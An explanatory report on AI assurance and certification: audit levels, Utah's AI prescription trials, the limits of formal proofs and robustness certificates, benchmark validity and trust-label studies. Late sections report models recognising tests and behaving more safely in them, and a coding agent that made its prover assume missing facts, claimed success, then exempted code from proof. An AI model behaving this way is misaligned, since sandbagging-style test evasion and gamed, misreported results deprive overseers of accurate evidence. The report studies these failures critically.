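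Aviation and information security already have versions of this rule, but AI developers update their products far more often, and nobody has agreed how big a change must be to trigger a review. Too low a threshold could keep a certificate under review most of the time, while too high a threshold could let many small updates add up to a different product without any review.

The researchers list automatic downgrading as an AAL-3 method because it needs continuous monitoring. AAL-1 auditors leave after a few weeks and would depend on the company to tell them about changes. A plain expiry date, which the researchers also suggest, needs no monitoring and would suit AAL-1 better.

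### The UK plan to certify people, processes or firms

The UK government applied the idea of stages to assessors. Its 2025 roadmap compares three ways of showing buyers that an assessor is competent, and leaves aside the certification of AI products.

The government could certify or register individuals, as it does in law and dentistry. It considered this the most promising option in the near term, but thought it might be too early to create a regulated body and a professional standard, because nobody had settled which skills AI assurance requires. Some certificates already exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge.

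Another option was a quality mark for a process, such as a method for auditing bias. The government worried that a mark would imply a consensus that does not exist, and that a certified process would be hard to update as practice improved. Assessors also combine processes differently for each client, so a mark for one process would cover only part of what a buyer receives. Small firms may not be able to afford certification, which takes six months to a year on average under Common Criteria, the scheme for IT security products.

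The government also considered accrediting whole firms through UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and few standards exist to accredit them against. UKAS was already piloting a narrower accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

The government decided to convene a consortium to do the preparatory work for a profession, rather than choose one of these options outright. In its first year the consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that assessors need from their clients. A scheme to certify people could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications planned for spring 2026.

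An advantage of this order is that the first year's work gives buyers no badge to misread. But the consortium could finish the code, the framework and the map without anyone learning whether qualified auditors find more faults than unqualified ones. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, so an auditor thoroughly trained in the usual tools could still be using bad ones. The consortium would have a better reason to move to the next stage if certified auditors found more faults than uncertified ones in a trial that gave both groups the same faulty products.

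### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions for acne

Utah has applied staged use to an AI product that treats patients. The state can relax one of its rules for one company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Under such an agreement, Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne creams to adults without an office visit. It chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data.

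ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages in a trial that ends on 5 October 2027. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample.

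The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter requirements for moving to the next stage. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only after the physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, over hundreds of cases, and the system has missed no "hard stops". A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the system to refuse or refer the patient. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A severe adverse event at any stage returns the product to full physician review. Patients keep the right to sue for malpractice throughout, so the company does not get the immunity that critics of some other schemes fear.

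How much would a perfect first stage prove? Suppose that all of the first 100 prescriptions are right. If the AI's true error rate is *q*, and errors occur independently, then

chance of no errors in 100 prescriptions = (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰

With an error rate of 1%, this chance is 37%, so a clean run would be unremarkable. With an error rate of 3%, it is just under 5%. Statisticians commonly treat a rate as ruled out, at 95% confidence, when it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. So 100 clean cases rule out error rates above about 3% but are compatible with anything below that. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases. (The same arithmetic explains why carmakers need so many test miles to demonstrate a low crash rate.)

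| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

At an error rate of 3%, the AI would write about 15 wrong prescriptions for the 500 patients in the second stage, and each would go out before a physician saw it. That may be tolerable for a mild cream with a same-day review, but not for a heart drug. The state says it demands more evidence as the possible harm rises.

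The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, 100 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. A second physician helps, but less so if both have read the AI's suggestion and tend to accept it. Neither physician can see delayed harm when reviewing a case, such as a skin reaction that begins a week later.

The evidence on hard stops could be even weaker, because it comes only from patients who should trigger one. If 10 of the 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the system caught all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such cases in the long run. For pregnant patients, this figure is more useful than the overall error rate.

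A product can pass the 95% agreement rule even if physicians disagree with some of its prescriptions. If they disagreed with 5 out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams. But the threshold is not demanding for this company, which reported more than 96% agreement before the trial.

### Moving up on a count or a date

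Staged use doesn't protect people if a product advances simply because time has passed. Utah's initial agreements last at most 12 months, and physician review costs money, so a company has reasons to want to reach the next stage soon. In the ASCO account, the first stage ends after a certain number of patients. A legislature could make a similar mistake with the audit levels by requiring AAL-3 from 2027 because Brundage and colleagues thought it might be ready by then.

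Utah's earlier trial of an AI from the company Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, gives some evidence on whether officials resist this pressure. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The state later changed the terms so that each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. If there were five groups of equal size, for example, each would have had only 50 cases under the old rule, and 50 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. With 250 such cases, that rate falls to 1.2%.

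After seven months, the state also had not promoted the product past the first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share that at least one physician found appropriate to 97%. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The measures differ, so the later figures do not refute the earlier one, but they show why a company's claims before launch should not count towards promotion.

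A count of cases can also mislead if the product changes partway through. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. Tuning may well help patients, but the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version. The rule that certificates lapse after a material change would restart the count, at least for the kinds of case the tuning affects.

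### Readers who see only "approved"

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) states in its agreement with Doctronic that the arrangement is not an "endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI, and it applies the same disclaimer to every trial in the programme. Nevertheless, Bruce's (2026) headline was *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology wrote that Nolla Health had received "regulatory approval". Someone paying $4.99 a month for acne treatment is unlikely to distinguish approval of a trial from approval of a product.

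Officials can also overstate what the evidence shows. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), by the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic trial in April 2026. The board wanted the trial suspended. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused, on the grounds that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care". At the time, a clinician had to authorise every prescription renewal, so the safety record came from the AI and clinicians together and could not show how the AI would perform alone. The state was more careful in a status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after the tool went live. It had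 received no reports of serious safety incidents, but wrote that it was too early for firm conclusions and that it lacked robust evidence of benefit.

The word "audit" is easy to misread in the same way. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. A buyer who knows about financial audits may therefore expect more assurance than three weeks of testing through an API can provide.

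Supporters of staged use can reply that the people who run a scheme could call AAL-1 a "limited review" and reserve "audit" for AAL-2 and above. They could also withhold public badges at the lowest stage and send the full report only to purchasing managers, who have a reason to read it. Experiments on graded labels can test whether ordinary readers notice the grade.

In Utah, misreading does little harm while a physician approves every prescription. The danger grows in the last stage, when a physician might check only one prescription in ten but the app may look the same to a patient. An on-screen notice that no doctor has checked this prescription would probably inform patients better than a disclaimer in a contract.

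### A low stage that becomes permanent

Companies also have reasons not to move to higher assurance levels. An AAL-2 audit costs perhaps two or three times as much as an AAL-1 audit, and a buyer who asks only whether a company "has an audit" gives it no reason to pay the difference. A recommended minimum can easily become the usual practice. The UK plan has a similar weakness because the government set no date for the certification scheme that is supposed to follow the consortium's first tasks.

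Utah does limit its trials to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law that the state published on 24 November 2026. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician's evaluation of the specific output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards does not count. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under temporary agreements, so a company could not stay permanently in the later stages of the acne trial.

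Pressure to make such products permanent could still be strong. A US senator has drafted a bill under which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, would test paying for AI that performs clinical work on its own. Utah is also expanding its programme. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported new contracts with two large health systems and other companies on 6 October, before the acne trial could have produced results. Once clinics depend on a tool, ending its agreement means taking a service away from patients, and legislators may prefer to change the law instead. If an agreement stated from the start what evidence would justify permanent use, it would be harder to approve permanent use without that evidence.

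Staying at a low stage is sometimes reasonable. Brundage and colleagues think that lower levels may be appropriate where an audit's mistakes would do little harm. If several thousand acne prescriptions turned out well, checking a sample might be all the oversight the product ever needed. But a product at a low stage should not receive benefits that require stronger evidence, such as protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers can allow the product while withholding those benefits. Utah's draft does this for malpractice because it would bar any temporary agreement from waiving a company's liability.

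## What a partial proof or a passed test leaves unshown

A rule that limits a seller's claims to the evidence works only if somebody can tell what the evidence covers. That is hard to tell even for a mathematical proof, the strongest evidence anyone can have about software. A proof, a certificate or a test score can be correct and still leave a buyer believing something false about the product.

### The assumptions under a proof

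Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification, provided certain assumptions hold. Engineers write the specification, and they usually assume that the operating system, the network and the proof-checking software work as expected. If they leave something out of the specification or an assumption is wrong, the program can fail even if the proof contains no mistake.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers and have to act as one) whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports the 16 bugs they found, all in or around the places where verified code meets something else.

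| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | One system deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | The researchers switched off the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed |
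| The verification tools | 3 | When the proving software crashed, one tool reported that the program had passed, whatever the program was |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang. A customer who took "proved correct" to mean "will stay up and keep my data" would have been wrong, although the proofs were sound. Even experts disagreed about what one specification promised. That system's original code prevented repeated requests, but the specification did not require it to. The developers said they had known about this gap and did not consider it a bug.

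The proofs were still useful, however. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with each other. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing these totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But they give a good reason for the verified parts' success. A verified part can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools, so that the error goes undetected.

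### Proofs of software that AI wrote

Proofs used to be too expensive for most products, but AI agents are changing that. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify a collection of security software, including encryption and secure messaging. One component took about six hours of his supervision, compared with about six weeks of work by a junior developer on something similar. The proving software accepted all 49,280 small statements it had to check.

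One of the programs nevertheless could not communicate. It implemented SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, and the agent had swapped two of the inputs when computing the encryption keys. When Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the initial exchange worked but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs for this program covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside the permitted memory. Nobody had written a specification for the key calculation, so the prover had nothing to check it against. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would probably have missed the error too, since both would have made the same swap.

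Another error went undetected for a while despite both proof and testing. An encryption routine worked correctly at the smallest of several security settings and passed the official test cases for that setting. Only the test cases for the larger settings exposed the fault.

A seller could truthfully advertise this collection as having passed 49,280 proofs. Philipp proved full correctness for only a few components, so the figure is little evidence that the encryption works, and most buyers would not realise this. He lists what he proved and what he only tested for each component, but that breakdown would not fit on a badge.

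A dispute about cryptographic software from the company Cryspen concerns this kind of communication. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's libraries, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi places nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), that nobody had found a bug in the verified code and that the company documents which parts it has verified. The current version of Kobeissi's paper dates from June and adds many of the findings, so the reply does not answer all of them.

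Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree on more than the title *Verification Theatre* suggests. Bhargavan writes that verified libraries need testing as much as any others, and recalls that in nine years his team twice found errors in the specifications of an earlier library. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in Cryspen's, but reports that the two projects differ in how clearly they document the limits of their proofs. Since both projects have such gaps, a buyer's best protection is a clear statement of what the proofs do not cover. Cryspen began revising its documentation the week Bhargavan replied.

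A proved theorem can also guarantee less than it seems to. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved much of it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems states that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This would also be true of a compressor that left every file unchanged, so the theorem does not by itself show that lean-zip makes files smaller. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

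kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another AI agent attacked the program with 105 million automatically generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a remarkable result for this kind of software. It did find a way to crash the program through its archive reader, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in the software on which every Lean program runs.

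Proof checkers occasionally fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem. The disproof was false, but both Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, and a separate checker called nanoda accepted it (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July. According to the project's own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. So a second checker still helps, if users keep both up to date.

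An engineer would be unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident. But Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are good at exploiting these bugs. Brossard points out that any safety certification based on Lean proofs would need to be rechecked with the corrected version. Other industries face the same risk. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing found errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on when approving hardware designs.

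### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Nobody can write a full specification of "recognises a melanoma", so researchers prove narrower properties of image classifiers. One is robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier go wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to obtain a guarantee of this robustness for almost any classifier.

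Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the top answer wins a share *p*A of the votes and the runner-up a share *p*B. Then no alteration of the original image smaller than *R* can change the answer, where

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, on a scale where each colour value in the image runs from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values.

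The method works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes don't change. With two possible answers, Cohen and colleagues prove that an alteration of size *d* can reduce the winner's share to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts back to a probability. That share stays above one half as long as *d* is smaller than *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*A), which equals *R* when *p*B is 1 − *p*A.

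With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An alteration of size 1.16 spread evenly over all of them changes each by 1.16/√150,528, which is about 0.003, or 0.3% of the brightness range. This is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker could instead spread the same alteration over only 100 values, changing each by about 12%.

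Suppose an app that assesses acne from photographs had this certificate. If a slightly brighter lamp raised every colour value by 1% of the range, the change would have a size of 3.9, more than three times the certified radius. Rotating the picture a little or shifting it sideways can change many values by much more. The app might well handle these changes, but the certificate is no evidence that it would. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds that a high certified score on one set of images does not generally carry over to very different images, which could include photographs from another type of camera.

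The guarantee also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The classifier they tuned for a radius of 1.0 classified 57% of the images correctly, and 37% both correctly and with a certificate of at least that radius. For a radius of 3.0, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. The certificates are also statistical. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the method had up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large.

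Most importantly, the certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for all similar images. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns one fixed answer for 75% of the noisy copies of any image. With *σ* = 0.5, every image would receive a certificate with a radius of 0.34, even though the classifier would be useless.

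### Whether a narrow guarantee does harm

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may harm security. Someone who has bought a "certified" defence may see no need for any other. An attacker who has already altered an image can receive a certificate for the altered version. If attackers can see the certificates, they learn where alterations cannot succeed and can search elsewhere. The researchers therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

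A valid certificate, however narrow, rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters because, as Brau and colleagues recount, researchers repeatedly proposed defences that worked against the attacks of the day and then failed against stronger ones. Proofs have a similar benefit in ordinary software. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that engineers who verified parts of the Rust programming language's standard library found no memory-safety holes that earlier testing had missed. The proofs were still useful because they cover every input within their scope, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

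Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection helps and that most people who use certificates today are specialists. They still argue that, as the technique spreads, the word "guarantee" will mislead other users, who may then neglect better precautions. This is plausible, but they did not measure how anyone behaves after receiving a certificate. Their strongest evidence is about what certificates leave out, and an owner who already knows about those gaps loses nothing by having a certificate.

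The defence requires the certificate to be true. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found flaws in the software behind another certification method. In one demonstration, the software certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although the researchers could find adversarial examples within the certified distance. They discovered the flaws while formally verifying a certifier of this type.

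### Benchmarks that measure something else

Most claims about general-purpose AI models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is valid to the extent that its score measures the quality in its name. Suppose a developer measures "honesty" with difficult factual questions. A larger model has learned more facts, so its score might rise from 60% to 80% even if it is just as likely as the old one to deliberately mislead a user. A buyer who relied on the score would wrongly conclude that the new model was more honest.

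In 2024 Ren and colleagues audited safety benchmarks and reported that many of the scores tracked general capability. Developers could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". Models and benchmarks have changed a lot since then, but it is still useful to ask, before crediting a safety score, whether a more capable model would have scored higher anyway. If a benchmark correlates strongly with capability, its score adds little to what a buyer could have guessed from the model's general ability. The benchmark may still have some value, since a more capable model may really be safer in some respects.

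In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed the validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They asked, for example, whether a popular set of programming exercises measures coding ability, and recommended eight improvements to benchmark design.

Even a valid benchmark result applies only to the model and set-up tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. The typical paper had tested a model well behind the best available at the time. The size of this lag is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the tests took place, and among papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known capability score, the typical lag was about a third as large. Among full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed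 whether this feature was on.

Readers of these papers would tend to underestimate AI, and underestimating a model's dangerous abilities creates false confidence that it is safe. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack when tested without internet access or programming tools, a regulator may wrongly conclude that it could not do so with them. Small restrictions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test set-up each left a model with 90% of its ability, it would show only 39% of what it could do. They acknowledge that the calculation treats the nine effects as independent, which real ones are not.

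### Models that recognise a test

Testers also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In 2026, developers' reports on new models, called system cards, have described models that can recognise some tests and act differently in them. Volkswagen's emissions software was designed to do this, but an AI model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows what this does to a test result. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of a certain kind of request. It recognises 60% of the test requests as tests and answers all of those safely. The testers will then observe

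5% × (1 − 60%) = 2%

Running more tests of the same kind does not correct this. A sample of 100,000 requests would estimate the 2% very precisely without revealing the 5%. If the model recognised every test, it could produce any number of clean cases, and the usual rule for turning clean cases into a maximum error rate would give a low but meaningless figure. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic or compare the results with records of real use.

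A model can defeat a check without treating it as a test. When one of Philipp's coding agents could not complete some of its proofs, it inserted commands that made the prover assume the missing facts, and then reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the code and banned the commands. The agent later started marking sections of code as exempt from proof, which is sometimes legitimate, so he could not simply ban that too. An auditor who read only the prover's final report would have seen a pass both times.

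### Observation, test and claim

What testers observed, what they were testing for and what the seller claims about real use are separate matters, and advertisements tend to merge them. For the tool that drafts doctors' notes, they might look like this:

| What the testers observed | What they tested for | What the seller claims | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover accepted a proof that every drug in the transcript appears in the note | Correct copying from transcript to note | "Never omits a drug" | Whether the transcript contains every drug the doctor named |
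| 99% of noisy copies of a recording gave the same drug name | Stability under small changes to the sound | "Works in noisy wards" | Whether the name was right, and how the tool copes with other voices and alarms |
| The model answered 92% of exam questions correctly | Medical knowledge in exam form | "Safe for patients" | How often its notes contain serious errors, and how many of them doctors catch |

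A larger sample would make each observation a more reliable measure of the property in the second column, but it would add little support for the claim in the third. For example, another ten thousand exam questions would not show how often a tired doctor signs a draft with the wrong dose.

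## Do certification labels raise trust beyond what was tested?

In most experiments, people who see a certification label on an AI product say they trust it more. The increase ranges from nothing to more than two points on a seven-point scale, depending partly on who issued the label, how much is written on it and whether people have used the product yet. It is harder to tell whether the extra trust is excessive, because researchers invented most of the products, so there is no real quality to compare the trust with.

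### A data-protection label on a medical AI

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, awards it to digital services that pass an audit against 35 criteria. Twenty of these concern security and data protection, such as encrypting data in transit. Others cover reliability, such as keeping the service running, and fair treatment of users. The label does not show how often an AI system's answers are right.

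The survey covered 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated each system from 0 to 100, read about the label, then rated both systems again, assuming both had received it.

| Rating | Without label | With label | Increase | Increase in standard deviations |
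|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 0.48 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 | 0.27 |

The last column divides each increase by the spread of people's individual changes. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had more effect when the stakes were high. Ratings did rise by more points in that case, but for trust the last column shows almost no difference between high and low stakes. The low-stakes ratings also started closer to 100, so they had less room to rise. The evidence that stakes matter is stronger for willingness to use the AI.

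Some of the increase may come from the survey's design. Between the two ratings, people were asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which strongly hinted at the expected answer. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label.

The answers to that question are the study's best evidence that trust extends beyond what the auditors tested. Of the 302 participants, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation if it had the label. For a medical AI, this means accepting a diagnosis more readily because the provider passed an audit largely about data handling. People may assume that a company that is careful with data is also careful with diagnoses, but the label is not evidence of this. In separate interviews with 12 people, some raised this problem themselves and warned that a label without accuracy figures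 could lead to "blind trust".

The interviews also showed how easily people misread a label's scope. Eleven of the 12 interviewees indicated that the security criterion covered what they had expected, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction".

### Trust in the issuer

In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust. The seals did raise trust among participants who trusted the issuing institution.

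This may help explain why Scharowski and colleagues found a clearer effect, since they used the label of a non-profit foundation with independent auditors. Their interviewees said that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess. A seal from an unknown firm might do little to raise trust in a product.

If the issuer's reputation matters so much, immature methods are more likely to cause false confidence when a respected body adopts them. If a national standards agency that had tested electrical appliances for decades began certifying AI products with a test that finds 40% of their faults, buyers might trust those certificates as much as the ones it issues for kettles. The same test from an unknown start-up would mislead fewer people. However, a respected agency has more to lose from a bad certificate, so it may be more careful about issuing one.

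Participants in the seal study wanted verification of AI systems the most, but they understood verification seals less well than the other kinds. Sellers could therefore profit from calling a product "verified" even if few customers knew what the verification covered.

### Before and after people use the product

Most label studies end before anyone has used the product, but in a 2026 experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and others, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The figures below are second-hand, taken from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary on the website of the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, so they deserve less weight than those from the other experiments.

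Some participants learned that their system was certified, and the systems varied in reliability. Before using the system, participants with a certified one rated their trust at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 among those with an uncertified one. Their vigilance was lower, at 3.67 compared with 3.87.

OwnYourAI presents these differences as a 10.7% rise in trust and a 5.2% fall in vigilance, but percentages of a rating mean little. If the same scale had started one point lower, the rise in trust would have been 15.5%. The vigilance rating is also hard to translate into harm. Before using a system, people can only report how closely they expect to check it, and a drop of 0.20 could correspond to a large change in the share of errors they miss or to none.

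After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability had the strongest influence on both. This is reassuring for products whose mistakes are easy to see, because users' experience can correct for a misleading certificate within one session. That correction is less likely with the note-taking tool, whose errors can go unnoticed. It also comes too late for a hospital that has signed a three-year contract because of a certificate.

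Participants who used an unreliable system were more disappointed when it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust. Advertising a certificate may therefore hurt the seller of a weak product if customers notice the failures.

Certification also had a benefit in the experiment. With unreliable systems, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer more often if the system was certified. The share of such cases in which people switch is called relative AI reliance.

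People can score high on this measure without showing good judgement. Suppose someone is wrong at first in ten cases where the AI is right, and right at first in ten others where the AI is wrong. If they always follow the AI, they score 100% on relative AI reliance but give up ten correct answers. To show that certificates improve judgement overall, researchers would have to find that people with a certified system reject wrong advice at least as often as people with an uncertified one. OwnYourAI reports only the gain in following correct advice.

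### Longer labels and coloured grades

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that uses MyJob, an invented AI system that decides who gets an interview. Some participants saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. Participants then rated the system on seven-point scales. The researchers measured belief in its competence, which they call cognitive trust, separately from belief in its goodwill and integrity, which they call affective trust.

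In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use the system by 1.10. The second experiment had 232 participants and added a longer label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group.

| Increase compared with no label, second experiment | Short label | Longer label |
|---|---|---|
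| Cognitive trust | 2.06 | 2.63 |
| Affective trust | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| Intention to use | 2.21 | 2.46 |

The short label raised cognitive trust more than twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although both experiments used the same fictional system and sampled mostly young adults living in Germany. Neither figure therefore reliably predicts how a label would affect trust in a shop.

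The longer label raised trust further, although it reported no test results. Some of the added trust is reasonable, because a list of requirements shows people what the assessors looked for, but it doesn't show how often the assessors would notice a system that failed a requirement. An issuer with an immature test could print the same list and gain the same trust. It would be useful to know how trust changes when a label also states the test's detection rate.

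The increase in affective trust is also odd, because one of the six statements averaged into this rating was that MyJob cares about the applicant's well-being. A panel of experts can check whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, but it can hardly check whether the software cares about them. People may have changed their answers mainly on the statements about integrity. Even so, a label that improves the general impression of a product is likely to affect beliefs about things that nobody assessed.

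In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had either no label or a green, yellow or red light for high, intermediate or low trustworthiness. Half the products also had an advertising slogan.

Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with the grade, and people were willing to pay more for a better grade. The data were about 10²³² times more likely if the grade affected trust than if it didn't (the Bayes factor). This is overwhelming evidence of an effect, but it doesn't measure the effect's size. The slogans, which were as vague as "Listens. Thinks things through.", made no difference.

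Ordinary readers therefore notice a grade. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to both green and red grades, rather than being more sceptical of them. Pfeuffer cautions that this pattern may partly be an artefact, because ratings of the red products could hardly go lower.

The grades in Pfeuffer's experiment described the product, whereas the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how thorough the audit was. Participants never had to distinguish a green light based on three weeks of testing from one based on three years, so it is still unknown whether buyers would trust a label less if it rested on less evidence. If auditors printed their assurance levels in traffic-light colours, buyers would probably think green meant that the product was safe, when it meant that the audit was thorough.

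### What people infer from a missing label

A label can also change what people believe about products without one. Pfeuffer found that people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. She describes this as a bias towards the middle, but her participants saw equal numbers of red, yellow and green products, so the middle was the best guess for someone who knew nothing else.

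In a voluntary scheme, a buyer who assumed that an unlabelled product was average would trust it too much. Companies would display a green light but leave off a red one, so unlabelled products would be a mixture of untested ones and ones that did badly. To prevent this, Pfeuffer proposes making graded labels compulsory.

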